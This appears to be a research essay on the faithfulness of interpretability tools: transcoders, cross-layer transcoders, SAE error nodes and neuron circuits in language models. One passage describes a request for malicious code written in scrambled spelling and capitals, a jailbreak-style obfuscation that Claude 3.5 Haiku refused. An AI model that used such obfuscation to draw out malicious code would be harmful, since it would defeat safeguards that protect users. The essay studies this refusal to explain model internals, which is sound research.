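For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT of 10 million features. With ordinary transcoders that have the same total number of features, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. Errors supply about the same share of direct inputs in both graphs, but the embeddings have far less influence in the transcoder graph.

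Path length could explain most of this. If a fraction $c$ of the input at every step comes from something other than errors, a path of $k$ steps reaches an embedding with a weight of $c^k$. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Those lengths would give

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

which is close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation mixes two prompts and treats all steps alike, so it is only suggestive. But it fits a pattern that Ameisen and colleagues describe. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT needed only features at layer 1. If a transcoder misses one link in such a chain, the analyst can't trace the path any further back. A CLT avoids this risk, although its shortcut may not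 match the steps that the original model takes.

CLTs also do better when the same comparison is averaged over many prompts. In Ameisen and colleagues' chart of those averages, switching from ordinary transcoders to CLTs brings the biggest improvement, and adding features brings large but diminishing gains. A score of 0.61 falls within the range of medians that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in open models, so it is not unusually low.

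The graphs people read leave out more than the dictionaries do. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the most influential nodes and count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt, their default setting kept 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70. A looser setting kept 236 nodes, with a completeness of 0.87, and a stricter one kept 27, with 0.58. The graphs behind the CLT comparison are also pruned. If the scores describe the pruned versions, part of the 39% and 63% comes from discarded features instead of reconstruction errors.

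### When the errors hide the answer

A low score matters most when the errors are at the step an analyst wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious code written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Although the local replacement model reproduced the refusal exactly, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active where the reply began, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them.

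Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT failed here because the text was so unlike its training data. If so, error nodes will be a particular problem in studies of jailbreaks, since people who write them often use strange text on purpose.

A feature missing from the dictionary can also be mistaken for one missing from the model. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts in which some animals leave a group, and studied whether the models choose "is" or "are" by first working out the number that will follow. They found features for the planned number more often when the answer was between 1 and 3 than when it was larger. They could not tell whether the models have special features for small numbers, or have features for all numbers and the transcoders learned only some of them. An analyst could infer from a high error share that something is missing, but not which feature.

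Neither score measures what the graph misses because the attention patterns are frozen. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature for text that follows the label "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified B as the correct option, because this step affected the answer by changing where the model attended. Attention patterns are constants in the local replacement model, not nodes in the graph, so a graph can score well and still miss the main step.

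### Error nodes inside the original model

An earlier method leaves the original model's computation unchanged and expresses its activations as features plus errors. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation $x$ is exactly the sum of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error $\varepsilon$, so they could treat every feature and every error as part of the model's own computation. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the activations' variance.

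They tested the method on subject-verb agreement. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the metric $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form to the other. A node's effect is the change in $m$ when its activation $a$ on one prompt is swapped for its activation on the other. Measuring this separately for every node would take too many runs, so they estimated it from the gradient:

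$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{other}} - a)$$

This underestimated the effect of some early nodes. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, then kept the nodes with the largest effects as the circuit.

Error nodes have incoming edges here, unlike in an attribution graph, because the original layers that produced the errors are still in place. An analyst can see which features feed into an error, but not what the error represents.

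To check a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues replaced every node outside it with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

$M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node set to its average value. The test covers only layer 2 and above, because earlier nodes mostly respond to particular words that may not occur in the test prompts.

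Fewer than 100 nodes in an SAE circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. That comparison favors the SAEs, because one error node is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those at the attention and MLP outputs did moderate harm, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform.

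This agrees with the results of splicing at different sites. Removing residual errors at every layer is similar to running an online stack of residual-stream SAEs, which raised the loss so much in Llama and Gemma.

However, the error nodes are not enough for the task without the features. Removing only a few feature nodes from the full model wiped out its performance on the task, even when all the error nodes were kept. Marks and colleagues also noticed that circuits built from better SAEs generally relied less on error nodes, and suggested that this reliance could be used to measure SAE quality.

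### Can later features make up for missing errors?

A later study used the Gemma Scope SAEs to examine what residual-stream errors do in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with the first noun, not the nearer one. As in Pythia, removing residual errors did far more harm than removing attention and MLP errors.

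The investigators first found a problem with average faithfulness. When the model barely prefers the correct verb, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take almost any value. For example, if the full model's preference is 0.5, the fully averaged model's is 0.3 and the circuit's is 1.3, faithfulness is 5. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model preferred the correct verb by more than 4 logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities). The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

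They then replaced the residual-stream errors at the phrase's last word with their averages, in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still averaged, they restored the later features with the largest estimated effects on the verb to their values in the undamaged model.

| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The strongest one at layer 18, which represents a plural subject | No real improvement |
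| 25 at layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| 25 at each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.9 |
| 3 at each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

In a separate test without restoration, they averaged the errors in four neighbouring layers at a time. Layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and groups that started at layer 18 or later hardly mattered.

The researchers suggest that the model builds some features gradually, with several layers each adding a part. The SAEs before layer 18 have no direction for the unfinished feature, so it ends up in their errors. By layers 18 and 19 the feature is complete and the SAEs there can represent it, after which the errors are no longer needed. The researchers call this cross-layer superposition, a term from Anthropic.

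The simplest version of their idea, that the errors feed a single plural-subject feature, failed. They also consider that the errors may hold ordinary features that the SAEs never learned, or older, redundant ones left over from training. They find it odd that a dozen SAEs in a row would miss an ordinary feature for something as common as verb agreement. But neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a feature that one SAE misses may well be hard for the next to learn too. To test their explanation, they tried to train a dictionary on several layers at once, but many of its features died and the training never worked well.

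A reader proposed a more mundane explanation, based on the finding by Engels and colleagues that only part of an SAE's error is a linear function of the activation. The rest may be distortion that the SAE introduces. Without the error term, later layers would receive unfamiliar activations and might fail to compute their usual features, even if the errors contained no information about the verb.

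The investigators replied that swapping in the errors from the prompt with the opposite subject pushes the model towards the opposite verb. The errors must therefore carry some information about the subject. The reader agreed that this made the objection much weaker, but thought both explanations could be partly true and suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the errors separately.

The restoration experiment can't distinguish between them. The restored features are the ones that most affect the choice of verb, and their clean values already reflect whether the subject is singular or plural. Restoring them nearly gives the model the answer, and would probably help however the earlier layers had been damaged. The experiment does show that most of the errors' effect on the verb passes through a fairly small set of later features.

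The results also depend on how the errors are removed. Splicing deletes an error completely, whereas the main experiment replaced it with its average. Deleting the errors in groups of four layers did more harm than replacing them with their averages. But when the researchers deleted the errors in the main experiment and restored the features, the model recovered better than it had after averaging, which surprised them. A useful control would add random errors of the same size at the same layers, then restore the same features. If the model recovered equally well, its recovery would not be evidence that the SAE errors contained unfinished features.

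## Do circuits traced in a replacement model match the original model's computation?

Circuits traced in a replacement model roughly match the original model's computation, mainly across short spans of layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in an 18-layer model and in its local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over the following layers. The traced circuits still ranked the effects of deleting features fairly well. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) add the risk that one early feature can replace a chain of steps in the original model. Circuits made of the model's own neurons avoid reconstruction errors, but they can be large and hard to read.

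### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which a replacement model computes its outputs in the same way as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains the idea with two sorting programs, which can return the same list but work in completely different ways.

In Olah's example, the original layer returns the absolute value of each number in its input. A transcoder can copy this exactly with two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and it learns to do so when the training data is random. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, in about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$, although the original layer processes $p$ in the same way as any other input. The extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty because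 one feature activates on $p$ instead of three.

A simplified feature of this kind shows the harm. Suppose it adds $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three outputs, where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and suppose no other feature is active near $p$. On $p$, the transcoder correctly gives $(1, 1, 1)$ for these outputs. If $x_1$ drops to 0.5, the original gives $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but the transcoder gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$.

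Adding the reconstruction error back can't fix this. The error on $p$ is zero, so there is nothing to add. Even when the error $\varepsilon_p$ is large, it is a constant, and it cancels out of any predicted change:

$$\left[\hat{y}(x+\delta) + \varepsilon_p\right] - \left[\hat{y}(x) + \varepsilon_p\right] = \hat{y}(x+\delta) - \hat{y}(x)$$

The correction makes the starting point right and does nothing for the response.

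In the two-layer example from the discussion of error nodes, the original model and the local replacement model both end at 4.5 when the embedding is 2.0. Suppose each original MLP always outputs half its input. If the embedding is halved, the original model ends at 2.25 but the local replacement model ends at 2.54, because it still adds the old errors even though the true errors have also halved.

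Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's response to small input changes (its Jacobian) as well as its output. Comparing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so he compares the two responses along random directions, which gives the same result on average. In the toy problem, this removed the memorised feature, but some other features stayed slightly distorted. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, which suggests that ordinary transcoders can be far from matching the layer's response.

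### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested the responses directly. They froze the attention patterns in the original model as well as in the local replacement model, so the two started in identical states. They then changed the residual stream at one token position in three ways:

- They added a random direction.
- They added the direction that a feature's encoder detects.
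- They changed a feature in an earlier layer and used the resulting shift in the stream.

They consider the last method the most realistic. Random directions may hardly matter to the original model, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions. They subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones at every later layer in each model and compared the two differences.

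One layer after the intervention, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real change and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with a prediction that has the right length but points about 37 degrees away from the real change, because its squared error would be $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

The discrepancies then grow from layer to layer. The direction of the predicted change gets gradually less accurate, by a similar amount for CLTs of all sizes and slightly more for the largest. Its magnitude can be very inaccurate, and is much worse with larger dictionaries. A predicted change with the right direction but three times the right length has a cosine of 1 and a normalized squared error of 4, whereas predicting no change gives an error of 1.

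Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes the errors in magnitude. The original model recalculates its normalization divisors after a perturbation, while the local replacement model keeps the old ones. This may explain the errors, but not why they grow with dictionary size, since the divisors are frozen at every size. Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, so in this experiment better reconstruction did not bring a more faithful response to perturbations.

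This test measures how well the local replacement model predicts responses in general, including many unrelated to a particular circuit. It can't identify which step in a graph is wrong. It also misses any effect a perturbation would have by changing attention patterns, which are frozen in both models.

### Why the graphs still predict ablations

A second test gives a more favourable result. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues deleted each feature in the graph from the original model's computation and measured how much the later features changed. The size of each change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the deleted feature's influence on the later feature, as calculated from the graph. A feature's calculated influence on the output also predicted the effect of deleting it better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did.

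A rank correlation depends only on order, so a high one is compatible with the large errors in magnitude. If a graph overstated every effect tenfold, the correlation would still be 1. The test also used absolute values, so it couldn't detect when the graph had the sign of an effect wrong.

Part of the agreement is also built into the researchers' method, constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so the model responds freely only after that range. For the rank-correlation test, the range was the feature's own layer and the next two. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another is nearly the same linear sum as the edge in the graph, so the experiment is almost bound to confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such effects come "for free". Indirect effects are more informative. For example, if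 a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, the experiment can test whether suppressing A also lowers C. Splitting the 0.72 correlation by distance and number of steps would show how much of it comes from indirect effects.

The case studies do test indirect effects. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the features for a sum ending in 5 also weakened, but those for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59, though, gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

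Another graph shows two separate routes to "basketball" in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, one through features for sport and the other through features for Jordan. Suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" and had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the routes are parallel.

These interventions are good evidence that the features matter to the original model in roughly the way the graphs show, but much weaker evidence for the strength of each connection. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed too little. In a case study on acronyms, suppressing one group at the usual strength had only a minor effect on the output, while suppressing it at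 five times that strength had a clear effect. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain the need for such strong interventions.

### One early feature for a whole chain

CLTs produce shorter circuits than ordinary transcoders, which can be a benefit or a mistake. The chain of seven Copenhagen features in the ordinary transcoders' circuit for the capital-cities prompt may contain little real computation, because a model has to keep amplifying old information to keep it legible as the residual stream grows. A CLT can represent this repeated amplification with a single feature.

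But the same graph from ordinary transcoders also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which these features reinforce each other across several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may work this way. If it does, the CLT has left out real steps.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training favours such omissions. They built a two-layer model by hand to compute whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons:

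$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them with one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and ordinary transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs, both reproduced the layers' outputs perfectly. The ordinary transcoders computed the second layer's results from the first layer's, as the model does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer, which wrote the final answer directly.

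The shortcut incurs a small sparsity penalty because the penalty depends on the length of a feature's output directions joined into one vector. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of nine layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while the lengths of nine separate features of length 1 add up to 9. In the type of CLT that keeps a fixed number of active features, writing to more layers adds no penalty.

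### Does this happen in language models?

The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder, averaging about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's direct contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while that of the ordinary transcoders was spread fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison used dictionaries from different groups, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

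Lange and colleagues' most detailed example is the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In ordinary transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The second group activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorisation.

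The intervention shows that the verb features can control the output on other text too, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the ordinary transcoders' graph is right. Lange and colleagues concede that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT's graph would be correct and the ordinary transcoders' graph would contain steps the model doesn't perform.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One reader, who cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs, wanted to see the toy CLT fail on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange replied that two different circuits can produce the same outputs even on unfamiliar inputs, so matching outputs is not enough to make a circuit faithful.

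A shortcut written by hand supports both of them:

$$i_{\text{short}} = \sum_{s,\,t\, =\, \pm 1} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

This one-step formula gives the same answer as the original two-step model for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. Outside that range they can disagree. For example, with $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives 1 and the formula gives 0. An intervention can make them disagree even on ordinary inputs. When both pairs differ, setting the result of the first comparison to zero changes the original's answer from 1 to 0 but leaves the formula's answer at 1. The trained CLT has different weights from this formula, so it may fail on other inputs.

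Another reader thought the licence example showed only that a CLT had missed one feature. The reply was that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, so it is not a one-off mistake. More case studies would help settle this.

Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of a feature's output directions at each layer, so that writing to nine layers counts as 9 instead of 3. A reader tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. This may be because the tanh in the penalty limits how much any one feature can add to it, however the lengths are combined. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. That would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

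### Choosing between CLTs, ordinary transcoders and neurons

Ordinary transcoders can diverge less from the original model's algorithm than CLTs can because, as Olah points out, each one has to reproduce the real activations after a single nonlinear step. A CLT also has to match every MLP output, but it can predict a late one in a single step from an early layer, where the original model may have used many steps. Ordinary transcoders can still diverge, since the memorised feature in Olah's toy problem arose in one.

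CLT graphs are shorter and trace more of the influence on the output back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs did as well as ordinary transcoders or better for the same training compute. The perturbation tests don't clearly favour either kind. Both predicted the direction of changes about equally well. Ordinary transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. If shortcuts had badly damaged the CLT's responses, one would expect it to do clearly worse in these tests.

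A third option is to trace circuits through the MLP's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B with the subject-verb agreement tests from Marks and colleagues. Setting all but about 200 neurons to their averages preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. These tests ran in the original model, so reconstruction error could not affect the results.

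The result contrasts with earlier work in which neuron circuits needed many more nodes than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two changes in method. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, while they used the values before the MLP's last matrix multiplication, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, which takes a gradient through a copy of the model with the nonlinear parts frozen and needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten.

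They then traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, which represented the general idea of a state, did not alter the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

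Neurons also stay the same from one analysis to the next, while transcoder features depend heavily on the random seed used in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed. Each had a million features, but only about 22,000 recurred across transcoders, and these made up 14% of activations. Two equally good transcoders could therefore give circuits made largely of different features.

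The main drawback of neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three such neurons are active in one layer, and transcoder features that combine two to four neurons represent "red" more clearly. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. And the method freezes attention patterns when it estimates connections, so, like transcoder graphs, it doesn't explain how those patterns form.

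Bushnaq and colleagues avoid transcoders in another way, by splitting the model's weights into simple parts. They consider the split mechanistically faithful only if the parts that seem unnecessary on a given input can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to break the model. So far they have applied the method to a small four-layer language model.

### What a careful circuit study should report

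A circuit study should report the loss increase of the whole replacement model with no errors added back and with attention free to change. Top-token agreement and KL divergence on the prompts under study are also useful. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports both for models of four sizes. In the smallest, the replacement chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that poor dictionaries can't explain why that model lacked the circuits under study. This conclusion is too strong, because the CLT in the toy model above reproduced every output but left out the second step.

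Studies should report what share of influence comes from errors at each layer and, ideally, at each token position. A total of 20% is much less worrying if it is spread over the whole model than if it falls mostly on the layer where the answer first appears. Studies should also score the circuit they interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller than the ones they scored and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

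Finally, the study should intervene in the original model and measure the effects one layer later, several layers later and at the output. It should compare the direction and size of the measured effects with the predictions, and repeat the main tests with attention free to change. Researchers should fix the strength of the intervention and the range of layers in advance, so that they can't choose the settings that happen to work. If a CLT shows a direct path from an early feature to a late one, the most useful test is to block the suspected intermediate step and see whether the late feature still activates.
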